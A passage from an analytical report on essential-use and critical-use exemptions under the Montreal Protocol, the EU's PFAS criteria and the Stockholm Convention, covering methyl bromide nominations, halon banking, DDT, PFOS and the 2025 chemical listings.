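Recycled stocks were more important for halons. Developed countries stopped producing them at the start of 1994, and some governments nominated essential uses for 1994 and 1995. The parties authorised no new production for 1994, even though firefighting was necessary for safety, because they judged that most applications had feasible alternatives and that banked and recycled halon was sufficient.

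Owners can recover halon from equipment they no longer need because it stays in a cylinder until there is a fire, whereas an inhaler releases propellant with every puff. Recovery also helped armed forces, whose equipment would have been very expensive to convert. As of 2004, developed countries had largely avoided essential-use nominations for military equipment by banking and recycling the halon they already had.

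Methyl chloroform, a solvent used in making solid rocket motors, could not at first be stored in this way. According to the 2004 *Progress Report*, the parties granted the United States an exemption in 1994 and 1995 for the Space Shuttle and the Titan rocket, partly because the solvent was chemically unstable and might not stay pure enough in storage for the most demanding work. The condition on stocks covers quality as well as quantity, so having a deteriorated supply would not disqualify a user.

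Annual use fell from 635 tonnes in 1989 to about 16 tonnes in 2002 and 2003. By 2004 the manufacturer had a sealed storage system designed to keep the solvent pure, and it planned to buy the remaining 102 tonnes allowed under the exemption. NASA promised to destroy anything left over. Better storage had removed one reason to keep producing the solvent, although engineers had not yet found a substitute for every use.

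### Essential use in European chemicals policy

*The concept of essential use for determining when uses of PFASs can be phased out* (Cousins et al., 2019) applied the idea to PFAS. It sorted uses into three groups, which follow from the two conditions in Decision IV/25, that a use is needed and that it has no alternative. Non-essential uses, such as those in dental floss and ski wax, do not meet the first condition. Substitutable uses, such as most firefighting foams, serve an important purpose, but other products can do the job. Essential uses, such as some medical devices and protective clothing for workers, are needed and have no established alternative.

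That year the EU's member governments asked the European Commission for a plan to eliminate all non-essential uses of PFAS. The Commission's guiding criteria of April 2024 apply the idea to a wider set of "most harmful substances", including those that cause cancer, disrupt hormones, or persist and accumulate in living things. As under the Protocol, a use counts as essential only if it is needed and has no acceptable alternative.

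The Commission defines an acceptable alternative as one that is safer over its whole life cycle and performs well enough for society to accept. The performance standard therefore depends on what society needs, even if a particular buyer wants more. The Commission leaves technical and economic feasibility to the individual laws, most of which already require assessing both.

Officials can consider the two criteria in either order and stop as soon as a use fails one. They judge what the substance does in a particular setting, not whether the whole product is essential. A substance may be necessary in a lamp for surgery but not in the same kind of lamp at home. Functions that provide only convenience, leisure, decoration or luxury should normally fail. Uses that pass should normally have conditions to limit exposure, and in most cases a time limit and a review.

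Calling a use "critical for the functioning of society" is a political judgement, though the criteria can make it look technical. The Commission's lists to guide officials are broad, covering energy, transport, digital infrastructure, defence, scientific research and cultural heritage, as well as the manufacture of key components for critical services. A company that makes a part for almost any large industry could try to fit its use under one of these headings. Another test is whether ending the use would have "unacceptable consequences for the society", which leaves open what is unacceptable and to whom.

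Supporters reply that someone has to make this judgement whenever a ban allows exceptions, and that published criteria at least oblige them to give reasons. Limiting the question to the substance's function also removes some of the politics, since officials can find a particular ski wax unnecessary without deciding whether skiing is worthwhile. The Commission leaves each law to specify who will assess and decide on essential uses.

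This is a good defence of having criteria, but the Montreal record is only modest evidence that such criteria can settle disputes over need. Few people would deny that asthma medicine or firefighting is necessary, and the arguments over inhalers mainly concerned supply, price and timing. The rocket motors were a harder case. The Panel's 2004 account explains why the manufacturer needed methyl chloroform, but not why the flights were critical for society. PFAS have many more uses, including many consumer products, so officials would face disputes over need far more often.

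The EU criteria have legal force only when a law incorporates them, and no EU law on chemicals defined essential use when the Commission published them. REACH was an obvious place to add them, but the Commission dropped its planned revision of REACH in April 2026, so authorisations and the PFAS restriction continue under the existing rules. Under Article 60(4) of REACH, the Commission could in principle still authorise a decorative use that has no suitable alternative if its economic benefits were large enough, even though that use would normally fail the essential-use criteria.

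## Whether an alternative is feasible for the particular user

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills insects, weeds, fungi and nematodes (tiny worms that attack roots). Farmers inject it into soil before planting, and food companies and exporters use it to fumigate mills, warehouses and cargo. Because it depletes the ozone layer, the Montreal Protocol ended its production and import for most purposes, in developed countries in 2005 and in developing ones in 2015. Few of its users could have met the essential-use test, because uses such as growing winter strawberries are not critical to the functioning of society. In 1997 the parties adopted a separate test for methyl bromide, Decision IX/6.

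The Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) reprints the decision. A use is critical only if the nominating government determines two things:

1. Losing methyl bromide for that use would cause "a significant market disruption".
2. The user has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for the environment and health and "suitable to the crops and circumstances of the nomination".

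As with essential uses, the decision permits new production or imports only if existing stocks are insufficient and users have minimised both the use and its emissions. The government must also show that it is making an appropriate effort to develop alternatives and get them approved. For a developed country, that includes having research programmes in place.

### From society to the user

Under the essential-use test, a use must matter for health, safety or the functioning of society. Decision IX/6 replaces that requirement with market disruption, so a commercial loss can be enough, and it lets the nominating government judge whether there would be disruption. The parties asked the Panel to review the alternatives and the conditions on production, but not the claim of disruption. On the American nomination forms, the claim is one printed sentence followed by boxes for "yes" and "no".

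The second condition refers to alternatives available "to the user". A fumigant that works on most farms may not be feasible on one with different soil, weeds or local laws, and that farm can still qualify. In 2015, EPA told American applicants they had to show that none of the alternatives on its list was feasible for them. However, growers did not have to discuss how well a product performed if it was not registered where they farmed.

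Whether an alternative is feasible can depend on local conditions. Canada's last nomination covered one grower on Prince Edward Island who raises strawberry runners, the young plants from which other farms start their crops. Growers elsewhere in Canada use chloropicrin, another fumigant, for the same purpose. The island's government does not allow chloropicrin on its own, because the soil is sandy and residents depend on groundwater for drinking. It does allow a mixture of about two-thirds methyl bromide and one-third chloropicrin, so the grower was already putting chloropicrin into the soil. Yearly tests since 2015 had found neither chemical in the groundwater.

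The Panel's methyl bromide committee concluded that chloropicrin could replace methyl bromide if the province authorised it. Until then, the only suitable alternative was growing the plants indoors without soil, which the grower was still expanding. Canada estimated that the grower could recover the capital cost by 2031. The committee provisionally recommended the full 2.85 tonnes requested for 2025, as the final step in Canada's phase-out. The island's yearly exemption stayed at 5.261 tonnes from 2011 to 2020, so a test based on the user's circumstances can also leave the exempted amount unchanged for a decade.

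### An American strawberry nomination

Strawberries were the largest American critical use for most of the period. The United States' *Methyl Bromide Critical Use Renomination for Preplant Soil Use* (2007) requested methyl bromide for the 2009 season in California, Florida and several other eastern states. Growers' organisations applied first, and the government reduced their figures before sending the nomination to the Protocol's secretariat.

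| Region | Growers requested (tonnes) | Government nominated (tonnes) | Area covered (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1,179 | 1,065 | 5,452 |
| Florida | 580 | 176 | 1,008 |
| Other eastern states | 273 | 93 | 534 |
| Total | 2,032 | 1,334 | 6,994 |

The US government added 2.4 tonnes for research, which brought the nomination to 1,337 tonnes. The parties approved 1,269 tonnes. Most of the reduction was therefore made by the government, which cut the growers' request by about a third, while the parties cut the nomination by another 5%. The parties had been stricter for 2008, approving 1,350 of the 1,605 tonnes nominated.

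The main alternatives were other fumigants: 1,3-dichloropropene (1,3-D), chloropicrin and metam-sodium, often in combination. Many growers already used them. In the eastern states, farmers with little nutsedge, a persistent weed, could manage without methyl bromide. The nomination covered land where the government considered the alternatives unsuitable, for reasons that differed by region:

- **California** limited how much 1,3-D growers could apply in each township, an area of 36 square miles. By the industry's estimate, 47% to 67% of the state's strawberry land could not use it. On hilly fields, irrigation lines also spread fumigants unevenly.
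- **Florida** did not allow 1,3-D on karst, a porous rock formation through which it could reach groundwater.
- **The other eastern states** had nutsedge on much of their sandier land.

The United States' *Methyl Bromide Critical Use Nomination for Preplant Soil Use for Strawberries* (2006), the file for the 2008 season, also described a timing problem. Growers might have to wait two weeks longer to plant after using 1,3-D with chloropicrin, which could delay the harvest past the weeks when strawberry prices are highest.

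Only some of these reasons concern whether the alternative kills pests. The township limits and the ban on use in karst areas are legal restrictions, and a late harvest is a problem because of prices. Decision IX/6 allows all these reasons because each affects what a particular grower can do.

The committee can also reduce a nomination without disputing that the grower needs methyl bromide, by applying standard assumptions about how much gas a field requires. For diseases in strawberry fields, its maximum since 2009 has been 125 kilograms per hectare under a plastic film that keeps the gas in the soil, and 200 kilograms without the film. It allows exceptions where regulations restrict the film, as California's did. The American file is inconsistent about the rate the government assumed. The summary gives 150 kilograms per hectare for diseases and 175 for weeds, but the table uses 195 for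 California. At 150 kilograms, California's nomination would have been about 818 tonnes instead of 1,065.

### Calculating the user's loss

An alternative is economically feasible if the user can bear the cost of changing to it. For farmers, the American files compare operating costs, gross revenue and net revenue with and without methyl bromide. Net revenue is what the crop sells for minus the cost of producing it. The loss per hectare from switching is:

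**Loss = (P₀ × Y₀ − C₀) − (P₁ × Y₁ − C₁)**

P is the price per kilogram, Y is the yield in kilograms per hectare, and C is the operating cost per hectare. The subscript 0 stands for methyl bromide and 1 for the alternative. Dividing the loss by the first bracket gives the share of net revenue the grower would lose.

Both strawberry files cite an economic study's estimate of 10% to 15% yield losses in California. The California Department of Food and Agriculture and the California Environmental Protection Agency (2012) valued the state's 2011 crop at about $2.3 billion from 16,000 hectares, or roughly $144,000 per hectare. If prices and costs stayed the same, a grower would lose about $14,400 to $21,600 per hectare. This range is only a rough guide because the yield estimate is several years older than the revenue figure.

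Whether a grower could bear that loss depends on the margin. Suppose operating costs take 90% of revenue. Net revenue is then $14,400, and a 10% fall in yield eliminates it. If costs take 70%, the same fall removes a third of net revenue. The calculation should also count savings, because a smaller crop costs less to pick.

Strawberry prices also rise when every grower loses methyl bromide and the total harvest shrinks. If a 10% fall in yield came with a 5% rise in price, revenue would fall by 5.5%, or about $7,900 per hectare. But a grower whose competitors keep methyl bromide would see little of this price increase. According to the study quoted in the nominations, analysts could not judge the viability of individual farms separately from the market. A second study quoted there projected that the industry's revenue would fall by 6% to 17% and listed foreign competition as a risk.

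Decision IX/6 does not set the size of loss that makes an alternative infeasible. In 2004 the parties asked governments that relied on economic arguments to describe their method, and asked the Panel to assess each nomination using that method. The parties hoped the Panel's reports would encourage a common approach. Until governments adopted one, the same loss could make an alternative infeasible in one nomination but not in another.

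Some nominations contained no calculation. The United States' *Methyl Bromide Critical Use Nomination for Post Harvest Use by NPMA* (2005) requested 147.3 tonnes for 2007 to fumigate food factories and commodities such as cocoa, spices and cheese. The applicant was the National Pest Management Association, whose members fumigate for food companies. The entry for the cost of alternatives reads "No data are available". The government wrote that it could not assess the effect on factories because the applicant did not run them.

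The technical case was more detailed. Phosphine, the main alternative gas, takes 48 to 72 hours to work in a factory, compared with 24 for methyl bromide, and corrodes the copper in electronic equipment. Heat treatment can turn butter and oils rancid, and many southern factories had no heaters. Better cleaning and pest monitoring had already helped southern factories cut fumigations from between four and six a year to two, and some northern ones went three years or more between treatments.

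According to the Panel's records, the parties approved 146.9 tonnes, which matches the nomination except for about half a tonne for tea, coffee beans and fresh produce. A plausible technical explanation could therefore be enough for an exemption, without any estimate of what switching would cost.

Later experience in a related industry gave such claims mixed support. Producers of dried fruit and nuts had also received exemptions, partly on the ground that they needed fast treatment in busy periods. By 2015 EPA reported that most of that industry had switched to sulfuryl fluoride, another fumigant, without market disruption, and that speed was not critical. The earlier exemptions may still have been justified, because American regulators first approved sulfuryl fluoride for some foods and mills in January 2004, and companies needed time to adopt it.

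### The size of the American exemptions

Developed countries received critical-use exemptions for 16,050 tonnes in 2005, the first year of their ban. The Panel's 2024 evaluation gives the amounts approved in later years:

| Year | Developed countries (tonnes) | Of which United States | Developing countries (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 9,553 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 5,356 | Ban not yet in force |
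| 2011 | 2,343 | 2,055 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2014 | 484 | 442 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2015 | 412 | 377 | 333 |
| 2016 | 270 | 235 | 388 |
| 2017 | 35 | 0 | 255 |
| 2020 | 34 | 0 | 55 |
| 2023 | 34 | 0 | 19 |
| 2024 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The United States accounted for about 60% of the first year's total, and the size of its nominations was disputed. It had requested 10,754 tonnes for 2005. At an extraordinary meeting held in 2004 to deal with the first exemptions, the parties resolved that each country should aim to reduce its critical uses "significantly and progressively".

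Existing stocks were the strongest reason to question the American figures. Companies in the United States held 12,994 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2004 and 9,974 tonnes in 2005, more than the country's whole exemption. Decision IX/6 permits new production only when stocks cannot supply enough. American rules also allowed methyl bromide from before the ban to be used for non-critical purposes, so a company without an exemption could still buy it.

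The committee has given reasons why a large stock may not be available to farmers who need it. Stocks are private property, some are for exempt uses or for other countries, and suppliers need a reserve for emergencies. These reasons justify keeping some stock, but they don't show that the United States needed to keep so much.

The first year's use also suggests that governments overestimated their needs. The United States used 7,170 of the 9,553 tonnes it was allowed for critical uses in 2005. The European Union used 2,530 of 4,393 tonnes, so the problem was not only American. (Some users without enough exempted gas may have drawn on older stocks, which would make the fall look larger than it was.)

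The 2009 nomination for California strawberries requested methyl bromide for about half the state's strawberry land, in line with the industry's figure of 50% to 60%. But it also included US Department of Agriculture survey data showing that growers used methyl bromide on only 23% of the state's strawberry land in 2004, down from 55% in 2002. One survey year may have been unusual, but a gap that large needed an explanation.

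Experience abroad supported the same conclusion. Spain received an exemption for 556 tonnes of methyl bromide for strawberry fruit in 2005 and almost none in 2007, while American growers kept an exemption for the same crop until 2016. The United States could have replied that Spain's success did not remove California's limits on 1,3-D, which the American nominations cited. Under Decision IX/6, that reply would carry considerable weight, because an alternative has to suit the circumstances of the nomination.

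Some evidence also suggested that the alternatives became less effective with repeated use. The two California agencies reported in 2012 that certain plant diseases seemed to increase after growers switched. After about three years, growers had to return to methyl bromide to clean the soil. The state had also lost a promising replacement that March, when the manufacturer withdrew methyl iodide from the American market. A one-season trial could have missed the increase in disease, and no field trial could have predicted that a manufacturer would withdraw its product.

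By 2015 EPA believed that strawberry growers had alternatives. Growers had learned to apply pure chloropicrin safely and to use 1,3-D more effectively, and steam and other non-chemical methods were moving from experiments into commercial use. A later field study, *Evaluation of Broadcast Steam Application with Mustard Seed Meal in Fruiting Strawberry*, found that steam controlled weeds and soil diseases as well as chloropicrin did, with similar yields. This is evidence that steam works, but a grower would still need to compare its cost with that of fumigation.

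US exemptions shrank every year and ended after 2016. The number of sectors nominated fell from 17 for 2006 to one for 2017. The user-based test delayed the end of methyl bromide use, but yearly reviews, falling quantities and required research kept exemptions from becoming permanent. It is hard to know how much faster a stricter test could have worked, since the same pressures also helped bring new alternatives to market.

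Developing countries had replaced 91.5% of their controlled uses by their 2015 deadline, largely through internationally funded projects. Argentina, China, Mexico and South Africa obtained exemptions after that date. The last exemption was for 19 tonnes in South Africa in 2023.

The Panel's *Progress Report* of May 2026 puts the total phased out over 30 years at about 62,000 tonnes and says the last nomination arrived in 2025. But according to the 2024 evaluation, Canada submitted its final nomination in 2024, for use in 2025, and planned none for 2026. The *Progress Report* may have given the year of use instead of the year of submission. The Panel received no nominations in 2026.

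### A use that had no alternative

Some developing countries used most of their methyl bromide to treat high-moisture dates, and as of 2003 the Panel had identified no replacement for that use. The parties therefore agreed to wait until two years after the Panel formally found that alternatives were available before reviewing whether those countries had met their targets.

A country seeking a critical-use exemption must apply each year and show that its users have no feasible alternative. Under the 2003 rule, the Panel has to act instead. The delay continues until the Panel makes a finding, and the country then has two years to adjust. The finding concerns the treatment of dates in general, so the Panel can make it without determining whether every packing house can afford the replacement. Two years may be enough to buy equipment and train workers, but the period is the same whether the alternative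 requires a different gas or a new building.

### Quarantine and pre-shipment uses

The Protocol exempts the largest remaining use of methyl bromide, quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, from its ban whether or not alternatives are available. Quarantine treatments keep regulated pests from spreading to places where they are absent or under official control. Pre-shipment treatments kill other pests shortly before export to meet official requirements. Governments can use as much methyl bromide for these treatments as they consider necessary.

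Countries reported consuming about 8,000 tonnes for these purposes in 2024, roughly half the amount exempted for critical uses at their peak in 2005. Developing countries used almost twice as much as developed ones. The atmospheric concentration of methyl bromide fell as controlled uses ended, but the decline has slowed or stopped since 2019. The Panel estimates that quarantine and pre-shipment uses release 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes a year. Scientists have also detected thousands of tonnes of unexplained emissions in China, so reported use may not account for all emissions.

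For pre-shipment treatment, the Panel considers several alternatives at least as effective as methyl bromide and safer for people, the environment and the products. They include heat, cold, irradiation and gases such as phosphine and ethyl formate. If exporters had to show that none of these was feasible, they probably couldn't do so for many pre-shipment uses. The Panel suggests that the parties limit the exemption for pre-shipment and concentrate on quarantine, where some treatments may need methyl bromide for a long time.

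The case for leaving quarantine outside the yearly process is that a mistake could let a foreign pest establish itself and do permanent damage. An exporter may also have no choice of treatment. India, for example, requires logs from Uruguay to be fumigated with methyl bromide before shipping. Heat or phosphine might kill the same insects, but the Uruguayan exporter cannot use them unless India accepts them.

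The classification of a use matters a great deal because only controlled uses are tested for whether a feasible alternative exists. Only the United States classifies soil fumigation for nursery plants as a quarantine use. Other governments treated it as a controlled use and phased it out. The Canadian grower had to justify each kilogram for strawberry plants through the critical-use process, while American nurseries could fumigate under the quarantine exemption. American nurseries used as much as 1,476 tonnes this way, according to a 2009 estimate, though the amount seems to have fallen since.

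Some countries have reduced their quarantine use of methyl bromide without being required to look for alternatives. China used about 300 tonnes a year on wooden packaging from 2012 to 2014 but only 2 tonnes in 2023, because it switched to heat. New Zealand's total use fell from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024, although part of the reduction came from moving fumigation to India. The country had tightened its limit on methyl bromide in the air from 5 parts per million to 1. Companies responded by capturing the gas after use, which doubled the cost of applying it and made stripping bark from logs a competitive alternative.

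In the net revenue formula, a rise in the cost of methyl bromide increases C₀ and reduces the loss from switching, so an alternative can become economically feasible without getting cheaper or better. A fall in supply may soon have a similar effect. The only American producer has said it will stop making methyl bromide by the end of 2026, and India and the United States together account for more than three-quarters of world production.

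## Alternatives that exist in some countries and not in others

The critical-use test for methyl bromide allowed for differences between farms, and the Stockholm Convention has to allow for differences between its 186 parties. A substitute sold in one country may be unlicensed, too expensive or useless against the local pests in another. The Review Committee assesses alternatives globally, and the Conference of the Parties then writes exemptions into the chemical's listing for countries that still need it.

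### What Annex F asks about alternatives

Alternatives can differ between countries on any of Annex F's six headings: technical feasibility, costs, efficacy, risk, availability and accessibility. Technical feasibility varies with what a country grows, since a pesticide that suits wheat may not suit other crops. Efficacy also varies, for example where insects have become resistant. Under the committee's 2009 definitions, a product is available if companies sell it, but it can still be inaccessible to farmers whose government has not approved it.

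Costs include those to health and the environment as well as the price, so a cheap old chemical may be expensive once a government counts illness and clean-up. "Risk" means the dangers of the alternative itself, which depend partly on local practice. A product that workers can handle safely with gloves and respirators may injure them where employers supply neither.

Under Annex F, the information should also reflect "due regard for the differing capabilities and conditions among the Parties". This does not entitle a poorer country to an exemption, and the annex sets no threshold for judging alternatives. If an alternative were affordable in 150 countries and too expensive in the other 36, the committee could recommend a ban with an exemption, a ban without one, or a restriction, all consistent with the annex. The list of headings is only "indicative", and the conference may reach a different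 conclusion from the committee on the same evidence.

Delegates disagree about how much a country should have to prove to get an exemption. According to *Summary report, 29 September* (2025) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a news service that covers environmental treaties, an observer from the United States told the Review Committee's 2025 meeting that parties do not have to justify their need for a specific exemption. An observer from South Africa wanted countries to present evidence that they had assessed several alternatives. The treaty is initially closer to the American view, because a country registers for an exemption simply by notifying the secretariat. It has to justify a continuing need only to keep the exemption beyond the expiry date.

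### How the answers become exemptions

Each country registers separately for an exemption, so countries with good alternatives can ignore it. South Africa, for example, had already banned the insecticide chlorpyrifos when the conference listed it in 2025. The South African government explained in a 2026 notice that parties may register for the exemptions for a limited time.

Specific exemptions expire after five years unless the conference writes a different date into the listing. Acceptable purposes continue until the conference amends the annex. The examples below come mostly from the committee's 2025 meeting and from Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), which covers that year's conference.

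| Chemical and use | Kind of permission | End date or next review |
|---|---|---|
| DDT, an insecticide, against malaria mosquitoes | Acceptable purpose | No end date; review in 2027 |
| Sulfluramid, an insecticide related to PFOS, in bait for leaf-cutting ants | Acceptable purpose | No end date; review in 2027 |
| PFOS and PFOA, two fluorinated chemicals, in South Korea's installed firefighting systems | Specific exemption, extended once | 2 June 2030 |
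| UV-328, which protects plastics from ultraviolet light, in aircraft | Specific exemption, added two years after the listing | End of 2030 at the latest |
| PFOI, a chemical related to PFOA, in making medicines | Specific exemption | 2036 at the latest |
| Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins in some replacement parts | Specific exemption | 2041 at the latest |

The PFOI exemption shows that an exemption may serve few users. A plant in Japan makes PFOI, and another plant there turns it into a processing aid for inhalers. The pharmaceutical industry's federation put annual use of the processing aid at about 15 tonnes and estimated that less than 6 grams of PFOI escapes into the environment. Seven parties have registered for the exemption, but committee members doubted that most of them produced PFOI, so they probably import it or the product made from it. Inhaler companies are testing other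 processes, but a new way of making the drug particles would require more clinical trials and approvals.

### DDT and malaria

DDT persists for years and builds up in wildlife, but health workers spray it on the inside walls of houses to kill the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The convention therefore restricts DDT under Annex B instead of eliminating it. A country may produce or use DDT only to control disease-carrying insects, and must notify the secretariat, which keeps a public register. The country must follow the World Health Organization's recommendations and guidelines, and may use DDT only when "locally safe, effective and affordable alternatives" are not available to it.

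The most important word in that condition is "locally". A spray that works in one country is not an alternative in another if the mosquitoes there survive it or the health ministry cannot afford it. The conference consults the World Health Organization about the worldwide need for DDT, but each government judges whether it has a local alternative.

Insecticide resistance can change that judgement in either direction. Spraying kills the susceptible mosquitoes and leaves the resistant ones to breed, so an alternative that works when a government adopts it may not work a decade later. Pyrethroids, the most familiar replacements, act on the same part of the insect's nervous system as DDT, and some mosquitoes resist both. Returning to DDT does not help in those places, so the government needs an insecticide that works differently, which may cost more or wear off sooner. It has to test local mosquitoes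 to learn which insecticides they resist.

India has been the main producer of DDT in recent years. At the 2025 conference, many countries, particularly in Africa, said they could not phase out DDT that year because they lacked alternatives for fighting malaria. The conference concluded that the need for DDT was "justified only in a few specific settings". It encouraged users to switch to other wall sprays or other classes of insecticide-treated nets, but it set no end date. The UN Environment Programme leads work on alternatives, in consultation with the World Health Organization, and will report to the next conference in 2027.

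The same decision included a request for a preliminary study of how to dispose safely of waste from the alternatives, particularly worn-out nets. The comparison should also include the cost of disposal, which falls on the countries least able to pay it.

### PFOS and the ant bait

PFOS (perfluorooctane sulfonic acid) repels oil and water, and manufacturers once used it in products from carpets to firefighting foam. The Stockholm Convention's conference of the parties listed it in Annex B in 2009 with a long list of permitted uses. The convention's *Evaluation of the continued need for PFOS, its salts and PFOSF* describes the reviews since then, which cover the availability and suitability of alternatives, how far countries have adopted them, and whether countries can switch safely.

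At the first review, in 2015, the conference concluded that countries might still need the acceptable purposes. It also noted that no party was still registered for carpets, leather and clothing, textiles, packaging, coatings, or rubber and plastics. This meant that no party could register for those uses again, so the conference did not have to decide whether the alternatives were good enough.

The second review removed much more. In 2019 the conference adopted decision SC-9/4, based on the Review Committee's report on alternatives and its recommendations. The decision ended the status of photographic imaging, semiconductor manufacture, aviation hydraulic fluids and certain medical devices as acceptable purposes. Two other uses, hard-metal plating in closed-loop systems and firefighting foam for fuel fires in installed systems, became specific exemptions. Both had been open-ended but were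 now set to expire at the end of 2025.

The only remaining acceptable purpose was insect bait containing sulfluramid, used against leaf-cutting ants in agriculture. Manufacturers make sulfluramid from PFOSF, a close relative of PFOS, and sulfluramid can break down into PFOS after use. Leaf-cutting ants feed on a fungus that they grow on cut leaves, deep in the nest. Workers carry the bait home and share it, so the poison has to act slowly. A fast insecticide would kill the workers outside and leave the queen alive. Brazil, the main user, has argued that no other ingredient combines slow action with the other properties a bait needs.

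That is a serious technical argument, though it comes from the country with the most to lose. Politics may also have helped, because leaf-cutting ants live only in the Americas and most other governments had no growers who would gain from changing the rule. At the third review, in 2023, the conference kept the permission and encouraged research on alternatives and monitoring of sulfluramid in the environment.

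The use of PFOSF may end because supplies run out before an alternative replaces it. An observer from China told the Review Committee in 2025 that, as of December 2023, China no longer produced, exported or imported PFOS or PFOSF. Brazil had bought these chemicals from China, but according to the International Panel on Chemical Pollution, Brazil imported none in 2023 or 2024. An observer from Britain and a committee member from Switzerland favoured moving PFOS to Annex A, which lists chemicals to be eliminated. A member from Finland warned that stocks can last a long time in processes that use very little.

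Firefighting foam raised a different kind of national need, because other countries had found replacements and the argument was about how long one country needed to install them. South Korea had decided to replace its foams but had not finished, and it asked the 2025 conference to extend its exemption until 2031. Many delegates disliked the precedent and discussed limiting the extension to South Korea. The conference agreed to four more years for both PFOS and PFOA, until 2 June 2030.

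### The 2025 listings

In 2024 the Review Committee recommended three groups of substances for elimination, and the conference listed all three the following year. The conference also added exemptions that the committee had not recommended, some for uses the committee had not known about and others for uses where it had considered an exemption unnecessary.

#### Chlorpyrifos

Farmers use chlorpyrifos against many insects on many crops. Negotiators first established that nobody wanted a general exemption for agriculture, then began to write exemptions for particular combinations of crop and pest. The final decision also covers leaf-cutting ants and locusts in agriculture, ticks on cattle, and borers and termites in the wood of building foundations. Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention* reports 22 exemptions in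 total. The treaty now permits two listed chemicals, sulfluramid and chlorpyrifos, against leaf-cutting ants.

Countries that wanted exemptions said that food supplies were at stake and that they had no alternatives proven to work under their own conditions. Others replied that the committee had already reviewed the exemptions, and that new requests made at the conference avoided scientific scrutiny. Both claims could be true. An alternative may work well without having been tested locally, but a government that bans the old product before finding out risks the harvest. A time-limited exemption gives it time to run trials, although the listing does not require it to.

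Commercial interests were also involved. The European Union had proposed the listing in 2021. AgriBusiness Global's *India* reports that India's pesticide manufacturers led the opposition, with their government's support. They received five-year exemptions for production and use in agriculture, animal health and termite control. A Review Committee member from India later argued that a review of another chemical's exemptions should aim to increase or extend them.

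Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 2 May 2025* (2025) also reports five-year exemptions for long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, fluorinated chemicals that repel water and grease. The exemptions cover certain semiconductors and replacement parts for vehicles no longer in mass production. An alternative may suit new cars even if nobody will pay to redesign and test a part for an old one. The conference urged governments to check whether the alternatives the committee described were themselves persistent organic pollutants.

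The United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025) notified the parties of the three listings. Because a listing takes effect a year after this notice, the five-year exemptions should run until 2031 unless the conference extends them.

#### Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins

These chemicals make plastics flexible and durable, and have replaced shorter-chain paraffins in some products. They are also used in sealants, leather treatments, metalworking fluids and ammunition. The committee recommended eliminating them with specific exemptions. Britain, the Maldives, Belarus, Thailand, Botswana, Venezuela, New Zealand and Nigeria supported the exemptions as presented, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). The European Union also took this position, according to EU Monitor's *EU position at the twelfth meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2025).

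Many more requests for exemptions followed. Governments argued at length over PVC in buildings, because some wanted to allow it indoors and others refused to allow it in homes. The compromise permits flexible PVC in construction but not in indoor living spaces, which rules out flooring, wallpaper and wall panels there. It also allows PVC for wires and cables in construction and medical devices, and for packaging film that does not touch food. Other exemptions include conveyor belts for underground coal mines, waterproof coatings, and adhesives for aerospace and defence. Some military paints and coatings are exempt until 2041, well beyond the usual five years.

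At the end of the conference, the European Union asked parties not to introduce exemptions this way in future. An observer recalled that the European Union had itself asked for defence-related exemptions for these paraffins. The Finnish committee member said that the defence sector had not been forthcoming with information during the review. This helps to explain why such requests came late, but it does not show that the military lacked alternatives.

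The listing covers mixtures that contain more than 3% of the harmful paraffins by weight, a limit based partly on what manufacturers could achieve. An Alaskan health group wants the limit reduced to 0.1%. The conference will review the limit at the meeting after next and the exemptions at the one after that.

#### Aircraft and UV-328

In 2023 the conference banned the chemical UV-328 without an exemption for aircraft. The airline industry had assured the reviewing committee that companies were changing to alternatives for water-sealing tapes and adhesives. After the listing, the industry found that UV-328 was still in these products. The mistake affected nearly 4,000 aircraft on order for more than 60 countries. Each aircraft contained only 8 or 9 grams, but countries expecting deliveries could have broken the treaty by accepting them, and several had opted out of the listing.

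Ethiopia proposed a new exemption, and the conference agreed to it in May 2025. The exemption covers use but not production, and expires by the end of 2030. Countries that rely on it must report every year on quantities, applications and progress towards ending the use. The conference also urged parties not to amend old listings in this way again. Delegates feared that companies would otherwise ignore the committee's questions and ask for an exemption once a ban began to cause trouble.

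The error was about availability. An alternative may have existed and worked, but it was not yet in the aircraft that airlines were about to receive. The committee had relied on an industry association that did not know what all of its suppliers were using.

### The exemption for very hot countries

The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol has a more exact rule for national differences. Air conditioners work less efficiently in hotter outside air, so a replacement refrigerant that performs well in a mild climate may lose too much cooling capacity in the Gulf. Some replacements are also flammable, which makes them harder to use in the larger quantities that powerful machines need.

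The parties therefore agreed on an exemption for countries with high outdoor temperatures when they adopted the amendment in 2016. To qualify, a country must have averaged at least two months a year with a peak monthly average temperature above 35°C over 30 consecutive years. An appendix names 34 countries, including Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Pakistan, Nigeria and Mali. The exemption covers only certain kinds of air conditioner, such as ducted and multi-split systems, and only where suitable alternatives do not exist. A country must give notice that it will use the exemption, which lasts four years and can be renewed. The Panel periodically reviews whether suitable alternatives have appeared.

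Under the Stockholm Convention, any party may register for a specific exemption in Annex A or B, whatever its climate or income. The Kigali rule limits eligibility in advance by temperature, which lobbying cannot easily change, so it is harder to add countries "just in case". But temperature is only a rough guide to whether a country has alternatives. It ignores wealth, technicians' training and local manufacturing, so a rich country may qualify while a poorer and slightly cooler neighbour with fewer options does not. A similar rule would be hard to write for chlorpyrifos, because no single measurement predicts whether farmers can control every pest on every crop.

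### Are the exemptions too easy to get?

Critics say many exemptions result more from lobbying and missing information than from need. The International Pollutants Elimination Network, a coalition of environmental groups, told the Review Committee that countries had added exemptions without justification. Down To Earth's *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical* argues that political choices at the conference were undermining the committee's scientific advice. One delegate complained that the requests had made the committee's work "seem irrelevant".

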